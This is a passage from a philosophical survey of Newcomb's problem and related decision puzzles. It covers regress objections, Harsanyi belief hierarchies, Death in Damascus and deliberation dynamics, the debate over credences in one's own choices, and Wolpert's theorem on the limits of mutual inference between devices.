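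This single diagram doesn't settle what to do. A follower of EDT conditions on the choice, and expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. A follower of CDT holds the disposition fixed and, if they think either disposition equally likely, expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both. So the follower of EDT takes one box and the follower of CDT takes both, even though they agree about every arrow and probability in the diagram.

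Wolpert and Benford could reply that we still haven't said which probabilities the player controls, but that is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. Fearful keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed when comparing choices, and Realist keeps the forecast fixed. These are close to the two readings of "what would happen if you took one box" that Horgan distinguished. Wolpert and Benford say they don't intend to argue for either game. Their proof that you can't keep both fixed is useful, but it gives a committed one-boxer or two-boxer no reason to switch.

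Forum writers sometimes cite this paper together with Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorems, but neither result implies the other. The theorems are about averages over all possible targets, while the argument about Newcomb's problem concerns one game with known rules. Wolpert and Benford borrow their method from another of Wolpert's proofs, which shows that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. They say this result doesn't resolve Newcomb's paradox either.

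### The hidden regress

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen and the computer scientist Garnett Wilson think the problem is badly posed whichever diagram is used. They assume that what is rational for you to do depends on your beliefs, and ask what you must believe to be facing Newcomb's problem.

Suppose you see the two boxes but have no belief about whether the contents of the opaque one depend on a prediction. Then you should take both, because you have no reason to leave $1,000 behind. This isn't Newcomb's problem, because the right choice here isn't controversial.

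You must therefore believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. Maitzen and Wilson ask in which circumstances you will take them. They can't be the circumstances just described, in which you know nothing of a prediction. They must be circumstances in which you believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. But that description ends with the same phrase, so we have to ask again. The belief seems to grow as follows:

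- The predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take.
- The predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take when you believe that it has forecast how many boxes you will take.
- The predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take when you believe that it has forecast how many boxes you will take when you believe that it has forecast how many boxes you will take.

Maitzen and Wilson think the regress can stop only if the answer is trivially "two". We could then replace "how many boxes you will take" with "two boxes". You would believe that the predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, and you would obviously take both. Anyone who thinks the problem is interesting has to reject this answer.

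They conclude that a full description of your circumstances would be infinitely long. Nobody could understand such a description, so they argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. They think the problem has this defect regardless of the predictor's accuracy or method, or the amount of money in the boxes.

### Must the phrase be expanded?

Suppose a friend tells you that she has written down what you will order at dinner tonight. If she allowed for the fact that she would tell you, a description of the circumstances she had in mind would include her telling you about a prediction of what you would order in those circumstances, and so on. You can still understand her prediction and check it when you order.

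Maitzen and Wilson are right that the circumstances matter. If the predictor forecast what people would do if they didn't know about the forecast, it would foresee everybody taking both boxes and leave every opaque box empty. The rules should therefore specify that the predictor forecasts what you will do once you know the rules. We can write this on a sheet of paper: "The predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take after reading this sheet." You can tell which sheet "this sheet" refers to without the text containing a copy of itself. A contract can refer to "this contract" in the same way, and a computer program can refer to its own code.

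Maitzen and Wilson say that "those circumstances" doesn't answer the question, because we still don't know what the circumstances are. But we can describe them in ordinary terms. You are in a room with two boxes, you have read the sheet, and the predictor has used a known method to decide whether to fill one of the boxes. An organiser could run this game with a statistical predictor like the one Neal describes, and an inspector could check whether she had followed the rules.

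The weakest step seems to be the claim that "how many boxes you will take" either trivially means "two boxes" or is short for a longer phrase. The words could instead refer to whatever number you do take, even though you don't know it yet. You can believe that a friend has guessed how many coins are in a jar without believing that she guessed 412, even if there are 412. Similarly, you can believe that somebody has forecast your choice without having a view about what they forecast.

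Maitzen and Wilson anticipate this kind of resistance. They say that objectors who merely repeat the short description, or express bewilderment, don't deserve a further reply, because something can seem comprehensible without being so. Their example is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", in which every word is clear but, on one common view, the sentence as a whole expresses nothing. The warning is fair, but the sheet of paper differs from the Liar because we can say what would make it true or false by observing the predictor's forecast and what the reader does.

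### Endless beliefs in a finite model

Game theorists handle endless chains of beliefs about beliefs with a standard method that John Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s. Each player has a *type*, which specifies how likely the player considers each fact and each type of opponent. A short list of types can generate an endless chain of beliefs.

Suppose there are two types of player, one-boxers and two-boxers, and two types of predictor, one that has filled the opaque box and one that has left it empty. The following four lines describe their beliefs:

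- A one-boxer gives probability 0.9 to a predictor that filled the box.
- A two-boxer gives probability 0.1 to a predictor that filled the box.
- A predictor that filled the box gives probability 0.9 to a one-boxer.
- A predictor that left the box empty gives probability 0.1 to a one-boxer.

We can now calculate a one-boxer's beliefs at any level. At the second level, for example, the one-boxer expects the predictor's probability of facing a one-boxer to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

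| Level | What the one-boxer has a view about | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probability that the box is full | 0.9 |
| 2 | The predictor's probability of facing a one-boxer | 0.82 |
| 3 | The predictor's estimate of the player's probability that the box is full | 0.756 |

At level n, the value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ. This differs at every level, so listing all the beliefs would take infinitely long, but anyone who understands the four lines can calculate the value for any level.

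In *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) formally modeled such infinite hierarchies and showed that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends the approach to players whose reasoning may stop after some number of levels. Every type still generates a hierarchy of beliefs, and each hierarchy has a type that represents it.

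Mertens and Zamir's proof relies on assumptions from topology, the mathematics of closeness and continuity. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1996) proved that a universal collection of types exists without those assumptions, but a consistent hierarchy then needn't correspond to any type. This shouldn't matter for Newcomb's problem, which has only a few basic possibilities.

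Maitzen and Wilson could reply that the model assumes a first level of belief that we can understand before we consider the second, because it concerns a plain fact, such as whether the box is full. They think that in Newcomb's problem even the first level is incomplete until we have spelled out all the others. Mertens and Zamir's theorem shows that infinitely many beliefs can have a finite description, provided that we can say what the first belief is about, so it doesn't refute this objection. But in Newcomb's problem, the first belief can be about how many boxes a person picks up, which we can observe without knowing anything about their beliefs. If that is right, the hierarchy has a starting point and the usual model applies.

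### The argument without a predictor

Maitzen and Wilson discuss three objections. One is that the problem doesn't need a prediction. You might simply accept that the million is probably there if you take one box and probably missing if you take both. In conditional probabilities:

- P(million | one box) is high and P(nothing | one box) is low.
- P(million | both boxes) is low and P(nothing | both boxes) is high.

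Maitzen and Wilson doubt that you could reasonably believe this without some story about a predictor, because you must also believe that your choice doesn't influence the contents. They point out that some people who sympathise with one-boxing have no sympathy for giving up smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Nozick conceded that one-boxing wasn't obviously wrong but called the similar choice in the gene case "perfectly wild".

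They also think the regress returns. The conditional probability P(X | Y) is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), so it is undefined if P(Y) is zero. If you are rational, you will give one-boxing probability zero unless you accept the two statements about what happens if you take one box. But you can accept those statements only if the probabilities in them are defined, which requires giving one-boxing a positive probability. You will do this only if you already accept the statements, and so on.

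But these seem to be two beliefs that depend on each other, and you can adopt both at once. Suppose you think that you have a 30% chance of taking one box and that the predictor is 99% accurate.

| | Million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| You take both boxes | 0.007 | 0.693 |

The four numbers add up to 1, and every conditional probability is defined. For example, P(million | one box) is 0.297/0.3, or 0.99. You don't have to fill in one part of the table before thinking about another. The conditional probabilities are still defined if you are nearly certain that you will take both boxes, as long as you leave even a tiny chance that you will take only one.

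The philosopher Isaac Levi would object that agents can't coherently assign probabilities to what they are about to choose, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, you can't fill in the table while deliberating. You could still learn the conditional probabilities from the records of earlier players, or use the more general kind of conditional probability in Joyce's theorem, which doesn't require division. Levi's objection is serious, but it applies whenever agents assign probabilities to their own choices, and it involves no regress.

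Maitzen and Wilson find the same fault in Horgan's modified gene case, where the gene makes smokers tend to continue smoking "when confronted with the present decision problem". They object that this problem is itself one in which a gene makes people tend to continue when confronted with the present decision problem. But "present" can pick out the situation without describing it, as in the sheet of paper example.

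### Rational opponents and an all-knowing God

Another objection is that all of game theory would contain the same circularity. One might define player A as rational if A does best assuming that B is rational, and define B's rationality in the same way. Maitzen and Wilson answer that this definition is useless, because nobody could learn what "rational" means from it, and they take the example as support for their own argument.

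They are right about the definition, but game theory doesn't need it. Two players are in *Nash equilibrium* if each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In the earlier game, two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing a is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 2. Checking this takes one comparison for each player and requires no definition of "rational".

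The remaining objection compares the predictor to an all-knowing God. If God knows what you will do, God also knows what you will do given your belief in God's foreknowledge, and so on, yet people seem to understand the idea of omniscience. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they don't claim to understand it. Philosophers have challenged the coherence of omniscience, so calling Newcomb's problem equally comprehensible does little to defend it.

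An ordinary example would have been harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. A physiotherapist might tell a patient that she has booked him an extra appointment because she expects him to skip his exercises. By Maitzen and Wilson's reasoning, the patient can't understand what she has predicted, because his circumstances now include her prediction. If the argument implies that every announced prediction about human behaviour is incomprehensible, the argument is probably wrong.

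### The prisoner's dilemma

Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They say a rational player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will. Since player A's payoff depends on whether player B cooperates, they infer that it depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on without end. They think nobody can understand this condition, and therefore that nobody understands the game.

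They exempt the repeated version, because a rational player can cooperate in it without believing that the opponent will. Tit-for-Tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, without assuming that the opponent will ever cooperate.

The inference doesn't seem to work even in the one-round game. The rules consist of four payoffs, one for each combination of moves, and you can understand them without knowing why anyone would cooperate. Maitzen and Wilson also note that their claim about cooperation is consistent with the common view that a rational player never cooperates in this game. If no rational player cooperates, the claim that a rational player cooperates only if she has some belief is trivially true. In that case B defects whatever B believes, and A's payoff doesn't depend on an endless chain of beliefs.

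They answer that if defection is trivially correct, the game can hardly be called a dilemma. But even if defection is correct, it can be troubling that two players who defect end up worse off than two who cooperate.

### Slezak's comparison with the Liar

Peter Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, accepts that Newcomb's problem is defective but thinks Maitzen and Wilson have misdescribed the defect. He replies that the regress is a symptom of a circularity that we can understand perfectly well. He also reverses their point about the Liar sentence. He argues that it causes trouble because it is meaningful and seems to be both true and false, and that a meaningless sentence wouldn't be paradoxical.

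Slezak reduces Newcomb's problem to two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that you choose the opposite of whatever you choose, which is impossible. Slezak thinks the predictor hides that you are playing against yourself, much as a prisoner does when the opponent is an identical twin. As you think about your best move, you have to represent the predictor's reasoning, which includes a representation of your own reasoning.

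The two statements do contradict each other, but the first isn't part of Newcomb's problem. Nobody recommends doing the opposite of what the predictor foresaw. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the prediction, and a perfect predictor can foresee that choice without contradiction, just as it can foresee the choice of someone who always takes one box.

| What you do | A correct forecast |
|---|---|
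| Always take one box | One-boxing |
| Always take both boxes | Two-boxing |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | None exists |

With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem is therefore more like the sentence "This sentence is true". We can consistently call that sentence true or false, and nothing in it determines which. Slezak's schema fits the earlier case in which a predictor hides a prize in the box it expects you not to take, because there you do want to act against the forecast.

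A puzzle that Haim Gaifman published in 1983 presents a choice more like the Liar paradox. Adam will win $100 if he avoids losing a game of checkers, and his opponent offers him a $1,000 bonus for playing irrationally. If Adam tries to lose to get the bonus, he gives up $100 to gain $1,000, which seems rational, so he doesn't earn the bonus. But if losing is rational, trying to win is irrational and earns him the bonus, which makes trying to win rational too. Each answer undermines itself because the payoff depends on whether the act is rational. As Greene pointed out, Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing whether or not it is irrational.

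Slezak also rejects the diagram in which a disposition causes both the forecast and the choice. He thinks the relevant brain state is the decision itself, and that basing the forecast on an earlier state leaves a gap in which you could change your mind. But the predictor in his own version of the problem is right 95% of the time, so some people may change their minds in that gap.

He proposes a laboratory version based on Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which electrical activity in the brain began about 400 milliseconds before people were conscious of deciding to act. A computer could detect this activity and put the million in the box, or leave it empty, before the subject consciously decided. The computer would need a signal that showed which choice was coming as well as when. It is also unclear whether this would still be Newcomb's problem. If the early activity is part of making the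 choice, the choice causally affects whether the money is there, and a follower of CDT might take one box.

### Other no-box views

Slezak's later article, *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), lists Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest, along with Maitzen and Wilson, as holding a no-box view. Maitzen and Wilson think the problem contains too little to make either choice right, whereas Priest thinks you ought to take one box and also ought to take both. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the standard version of EDT, came to deny in 2004 that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem. He compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that rises continuously and returns to its starting point.

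J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that any explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the structure of the problem incoherent. In the blog post *Against Newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes Mackie's claim that the paradoxical situation "simply cannot occur" and advises anyone who thinks they are in it to think again. This complaint differs from Maitzen and Wilson's because showing that a situation can't occur requires understanding what it would be.

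Mackie's claim covers only the problem "in its intended interpretation", so it doesn't rule out less mysterious predictors. With the usual payoffs, CDT and EDT lead to different choices even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Someone who rejects Newcomb's original story as impossible still has to decide what to do when a moderately good predictor offers them two boxes.

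## Predicting the predictor when its forecast depends on your choice

Even if you accept that a fairly good predictor could exist, you may find it hard to work out what it has predicted. Its forecast tends to match your choice, so to estimate the forecast you have to estimate what you will choose. You intend to choose whatever your decision theory recommends, but if that recommendation depends on the forecast, you have to estimate the forecast first. This regress can arise even for someone who fully understands the description of Newcomb's problem, unlike Maitzen and Wilson's hidden regress, which was about what that description means.

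### Why Newcomb's problem escapes the regress

Let x be your credence that you will take one box, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. The probability that the million is there is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), which is 0.01 + 0.98x. By CDT's formula, the two acts are worth

- one-boxing: $10,000 + $980,000x
- two-boxing: $11,000 + $980,000x

A follower of CDT can't work out what either act is worth without predicting her own choice. But two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of x, so she can choose without finishing the estimate. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) describes how such a person becomes steadily more pessimistic about the million as she grows more confident that she will take both boxes, though her ranking of the two acts never changes.

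EDT avoids the regress in another way, by conditioning on each act in turn, so you don't need to know how likely you are to do either.

This works only if the conditional probabilities stay the same while you deliberate. If the predictor detected your disposition, and you notice that disposition before you choose, your act gives you no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence of EDT, after the feeling that reveals to the agent what the predictor detected. Critics have used models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it succeeds on an adequate account of deliberation, though he describes his proposal as modest. If he is right, a follower of EDT must sometimes take into account what she learns about herself.

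### Death in Damascus

The regress does matter in a problem that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version of an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

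Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using reliable predictions. The man will die if the book lists the city he is in, and survive if it lists the other one. He can't change the entry, but his going to either city is strong evidence that the book lists that city.

Suppose you are in Damascus, the book is right 90% of the time about people who go to either city, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Let x now be your credence that you will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is waiting there is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. So by CDT's formula,

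- Aleppo is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 1 = 8 − 8x
- Damascus is worth 10 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x

| Your credence that you will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 3 |
| 7/16 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

If you are sure you will stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks much better, so you decide to leave. But once you are sure you will leave, Damascus looks much better. Neither choice is *ratifiable*, because neither still looks best by causal reasoning once you are confident you will make it.

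The two cities are equally good when 8 − 8x = 1 + 8x, which gives x = 7/16. At this fixed point, you think Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.45, and the slightly better chance of surviving there exactly makes up for the journey, so you have no reason to change your mind in either direction.

EDT avoids this trouble. Given that you go to Aleppo, you survive with probability 0.1 and pay for the journey, so going is worth 0, while staying is worth 1. If you follow EDT, you therefore stay in Damascus and probably die there.

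### Deliberating towards a fixed point

In the 1980s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process that takes time. You start with some credence in each act and calculate what each act is worth. You then raise your credence in the acts that look better than your *status quo*, which is the average value of the acts weighted by your current credences. Skyrms says such rules "seek the good". The new credences change your estimate of what the predictor has forecast, so you calculate again.

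In the Damascus problem, one such rule changes x by a fixed fraction of Aleppo's lead over Damascus, 7 − 16x. The table shows three versions of the rule, each starting from a credence of 0.2.

| Round | Fraction 1/32 | Fraction 3/32 | Fraction 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.556 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.467 | 0.675 |

The first version approaches 7/16 (0.4375) from below. The second overshoots each time but gets closer, and the third alternates between the same two credences forever. Armendt explains that a deliberator who adjusts continuously in this problem is sure to reach the fixed point, and one who adjusts in steps will reach it if the steps shrink suitably.

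In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) gives a general argument that a fixed point exists. In a problem with two acts, you can plot your credence in one of them after a round of deliberation against your credence before it. If small changes in the old credence produce only small changes in the new one, the plot is an unbroken line. It starts on or above the diagonal, since the new credence can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, since the new credence can't be above 1. So it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the credence doesn't change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of acts and states. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that deliberation will reach the fixed point, and Armendt notes that with more than two acts there may be no stable fixed point.

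Arntzenius has to exclude predictors whose response can jump when your credences change only slightly, such as one that pays you only if you end up not quite certain what you will do. He argues that the laws of physics are probably continuous, in which case nobody could build such a predictor.

### What to do when the acts are tied

At the fixed point, the traveller knows how likely Death is to be in each city but still has to go to one of them. Causal decision theorists disagree about what to recommend at this stage.

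Arntzenius thinks a rational person ends her deliberation at a fixed point, and he treats her final credences as a *mixed decision*. Game theorists usually take a mixed decision to be a choice to act with certain probabilities, as if using a chance device such as a spinning wheel. Arntzenius objects that we hardly ever have such a device "stored away in some convenient part of one's brain". On his view, decision theory determines what credences you should have in your acts, but not which acts are rational. The theory therefore requires the traveller to have a credence of 7/16 in going to Aleppo, but doesn't determine whether going is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal also relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends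 Joyce's alternative.

Joyce requires you to use all the relevant information that is freely available before you choose. When a decision is unstable, each round of deliberation gives you new information about what you are likely to do, so you should continue until the acts have equal expected utility. You may then pick either.

Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary. CDT evaluates your acts by your current beliefs at every moment, so if you stop deliberating early, you should do whatever looks best at that point. A traveller who uses the middle rule in the table above should stay in Damascus if she stops after one round, but leave if she stops after two. Armendt accepts this, since each act is best given her beliefs when she stops. Because anyone who continues deliberating will end up with a tie, he recommends just picking an act as a shortcut in problems like this one.

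Andy Egan's examples from 2007 make this advice look worse. In one of them, which Arntzenius analyses, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he would like to press it provided he isn't one himself. Pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He gives himself only a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But he believes that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths and that nobody who refrains is. Once he is sure he will press, the expected value of pressing is −89.

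At the fixed point, Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but with those figures pressing would be worth 1, not 0.) There, CDT rates pressing and refraining as equally good. Egan and the people he consulted find it clear that one should refrain in such cases.

In a similar example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Egan objects that CDT recommends shooting even though she confidently expects to miss. Armendt replies that CDT recommends shooting only while she expects to hit, and recommends refraining once her plan to shoot has convinced her that she has the lesion. He suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping the deliberation after one step. At the next step, Mary would reason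 that people who refrain usually lack the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. Armendt's reply answers Egan's objection, but it does not show that the intuition is wrong, since an evidential decision theorist can agree with Egan without stopping at an arbitrary step.

Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* adds risk aversion to these models of deliberation, using a theory by Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse one plus the difference between them multiplied by the square of the better one's probability. Johnny's fixed point then falls from about a 10% credence in pressing to about 5%, but he still ends his deliberation indifferent.

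Breaking the tie is also a problem. Suppose the traveller knows that she always stays at home when two acts are tied. Then her credence that she will go to Aleppo should be 0 rather than 7/16, and with that credence Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus only 1, so the tie disappears and the regress starts again. The fixed point is stable only if she can't foresee how she will break ties, or if she expects to break them in favour of Aleppo 7 times in 16. Armendt says that the connection between the final credences and the act raises interesting questions, which he leaves for another occasion.

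The clearest practical objection arises when the traveller has a third option. Suppose a stranger charges 1 for the use of a coin that Death can't foresee. If the coin chooses her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. This is worth 4.5 after subtracting the average cost of the journey, and 3.5 after also subtracting the price of the coin. At the fixed point, CDT values each city at 4.5, so a traveller who follows it refuses the coin. But if she picks a city herself, Death is there 90% of the time, so refusing the coin lowers her chance of surviving from 50% to 10%.

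A causal decision theorist can reply that Death has already made his appointment, and that given her current beliefs, either city is about as safe as the coin. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same disagreement about what to hold fixed. Arif Ahmed published a counterexample of this kind in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the counterexample shows CDT considers too narrow a set of hypotheses about what depends on what, and uses it to motivate functional decision theory. In the two-city version, functional decision theory gives the same recommendation as EDT because it treats the forecast as varying with the decision.

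### When there is more than one fixed point

In other problems, expecting to do something makes it look better. In Fusco's example, you are in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go, and nothing in the other place. Let y be your credence that you will go. If the predictor is practically never wrong, going is worth $15y and staying is worth $10(1 − y).

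| Fixed point | What you expect to receive |
|---|---|
| Certain to stay (y = 0) | $10 |
| Undecided (y = 0.4) | $6 |
| Certain to go (y = 1) | $15 |

If you start with any credence below 0.4 that you will go, staying looks better, and deliberation that seeks the good makes you increasingly sure that you will stay. You end up with $10, although people who go get $15. The starting credence could come from habit. Fusco imagines that you have collected $10 in Hoboken every month for years and have only now learned the rule.

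Arntzenius requires an ideally rational person to be at the fixed point with the highest utility, which here means going to Secaucus. Fusco is also drawn to a version of CDT in which deliberation can pass through worse positions to reach a better one. From y = 0.25, for example, the value of your status quo would have to fall from about $6.56 to $6 before it could rise to $15.

Both proposals get the better result, but it's doubtful that a follower of CDT can justify them. If you think the money is probably in Hoboken, becoming more confident that you will go to Secaucus won't move it. Changing your credences because you would be better off with different ones looks a lot like choosing an act because it would be good news. EDT recommends Secaucus at once, since going is worth $15 and staying is worth $10.

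Fusco uses the dependence on a starting point to defend CDT. Adam Elga had argued that no single set of credences lets a follower of CDT both bet on a well-supported deterministic theory of physics and take two boxes in a Newcomb problem built from that theory. Fusco answers that an agent can start with the same credences in both problems and still make both choices, because deliberation changes those credences differently in each problem.

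She illustrates this with a second New Jersey predictor, who puts $20 in your bank account if the predictor foresees you staying in Hoboken, and leaves $5 in plain view in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better at every credence, so someone who starts with y = 0.25 becomes certain of going, whereas in the first problem the same person became certain of staying. This may be enough to answer Elga, but it makes the right act in the first problem depend on a starting credence for which we have no justification beyond habit.

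### Can you have a credence in your own choice?

All these models assume that you can assign a probability to an act while deciding whether to do it. Levi denied this, holding that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn denies it too. Rabinowicz sets out two of their arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

One argument starts from the idea that your credence in something shows in the odds at which you would bet on it. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, but would order coffee for a gain of more than 50 cents. Somebody offers you a bet that costs $50 and returns $51 if you order coffee. You accept, because you can then order coffee and gain $1. Another bet costs 1 cent and returns 21 cents if you order coffee. You refuse, because a gain of 20 cents isn't enough to change your order. If these bets measured your credence that you will order coffee,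 the first would put it above 98% and the second below 5%. Whether you accept depends on how much you can gain, not on the odds.

The example shows that bets can't measure such a credence, but the credence could still exist. A bath has a temperature even if the thermometer heats the water and so can't measure it. Someone who defines credences by betting odds will reject this comparison, which is one reason the dispute may be partly verbal. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price argue that the thesis has a valid core but that some of the apparent disagreement comes from using words such as "credence" differently.

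The other argument is that credences in your own acts would be useless, because you choose by comparing what the acts would bring about, regardless of how likely you are to perform them. This is correct for Newcomb's problem, where x doesn't affect which act is better. In Death in Damascus, however, x determines which city CDT recommends.

Rabinowicz examines both arguments and concludes that practical deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) goes further, rebutting many of the arguments for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction and suggesting several uses for credences in one's own options. Katia Vavova's comment on the paper reports Hájek's view that the thesis has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

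Levi's reply to Rabinowicz, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also discusses a weaker thesis, that while you are choosing you must treat each of your options as a serious possibility. Levi allows that an option can be seriously possible even if its probability is 0. The weaker thesis is compatible with a credence of 7/16 in going to Aleppo, so only the stronger thesis, that you have no credences about which option you will choose, rules out the models of deliberation.

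*Prediction and Decision* (2026) supports part of Levi's picture. It argues that a decision, like a prediction, leaves you with a view of your future, but that this view rests on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, which is different from deciding to walk. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't free the traveller from the regress. Her view that she will be in Aleppo tomorrow is evidence about what is written in Death's book, however she arrived at that view.

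If Levi and Spohn are right, the regress can't begin, because it starts with an agent's estimate of her own choice. But a follower of CDT needs that estimate, x, to calculate the probability that Death is in Aleppo, which was 0.1 + 0.8x. Without x, she can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1, and at 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9.

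She might try to estimate the forecast without considering her own choice, perhaps from a rumour that Death has a 40% chance of being in Aleppo. But if she also believes that the book is 90% accurate whichever city she chooses, then 0.1 + 0.8x = 0.4, where x is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, so x must be 0.375. Together, the two beliefs commit her to a credence about her own choice, which she was supposed not to have. To avoid this, she could treat the 90% as a fact about other travellers that doesn't apply to her. But then her choice would no longer be evidence of where Death is, and the problem depends on that evidence.

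EDT needs only the probability of each forecast given each act. If the agent can have those probabilities without a credence in her own acts, EDT still recommends staying in Damascus. A follower of CDT could reach the same answer with the worst-case rule that avoids the loss on the $1 boxes, since the worst case is 0 for Aleppo and 1 for Damascus. She could then choose without predicting her own act, but nothing in CDT justifies judging acts by their worst case.

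## When agent and predictor simulate each other

The traveller in Death in Damascus has to estimate Death's forecast from her credence about her own choice. If she and Death were computer programs with copies of each other's code, she could instead run Death's program to learn his forecast. But Death may have made his forecast by running her program, so the regress returns as a question about which computations finish.

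### Two programs that run each other

Suppose an agent's program and a predictor's program each start by running the other to the end. Neither reaches an answer, because the agent's run contains a run of the predictor, which contains another run of the agent, and so on. If the agent did finish after 1,000 steps, it would have completed a run of the predictor in fewer than 1,000 steps, and that run would contain a complete run of the agent that was shorter still. This is impossible, because the agent's program takes the same number of steps every time it runs on the same input.

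The argument assumes that neither program uses random numbers and that each runs the other step by step. Most of the ways of ending the regress described below drop one of these assumptions.

If only one program runs the other, both can finish. But if the agent runs the predictor and then does the opposite of the forecast, no forecast can be correct, as in Slezak's version of the problem. So no predictor can be right about every agent that can compute its forecasts.

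A predictor can escape this trap if its program takes too long for the agent to run. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, describes a game between predictors, which try to guess the next symbol in a sequence, and evaders, which try to produce a symbol the predictor won't guess. For any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor that stays within it. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources.

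### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert proved a more general limit, which would apply even to machines more powerful than any computer. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, treats anything that predicts, observes or remembers as a *device* that is part of the universe it describes. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. A device consists of two functions on U:

- The *setup*, X, is how someone has configured the device, including which yes-or-no question it has to answer.
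- The *conclusion*, Y, is the device's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no.

A device *infers* a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity equal v?", the device has a setup that gives the right answer in every history where that setup occurs. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

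Wolpert's theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. To prove it, suppose that Ann and Bob operate distinguishable devices that do infer each other. Then Ann has a setup that guarantees the right answer to "Will Bob's device answer no?", and Bob has one that guarantees the right answer to "Will Ann's device answer yes?" Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, Ann's device answers yes exactly when Bob's answers no, and Bob's answers yes exactly when Ann's does. No pair of answers satisfies both conditions.

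For a similar reason, no device can infer its own conclusion. It would have to answer yes to "Will I answer no?" exactly when its answer was no. So there is always something a device can't infer. Wolpert concludes from this that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the device answers after the event.

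*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates a related theorem that no two devices can *strongly infer* each other, which doesn't require the devices to be distinguishable. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and still guarantee the right answer about the other's conclusion.

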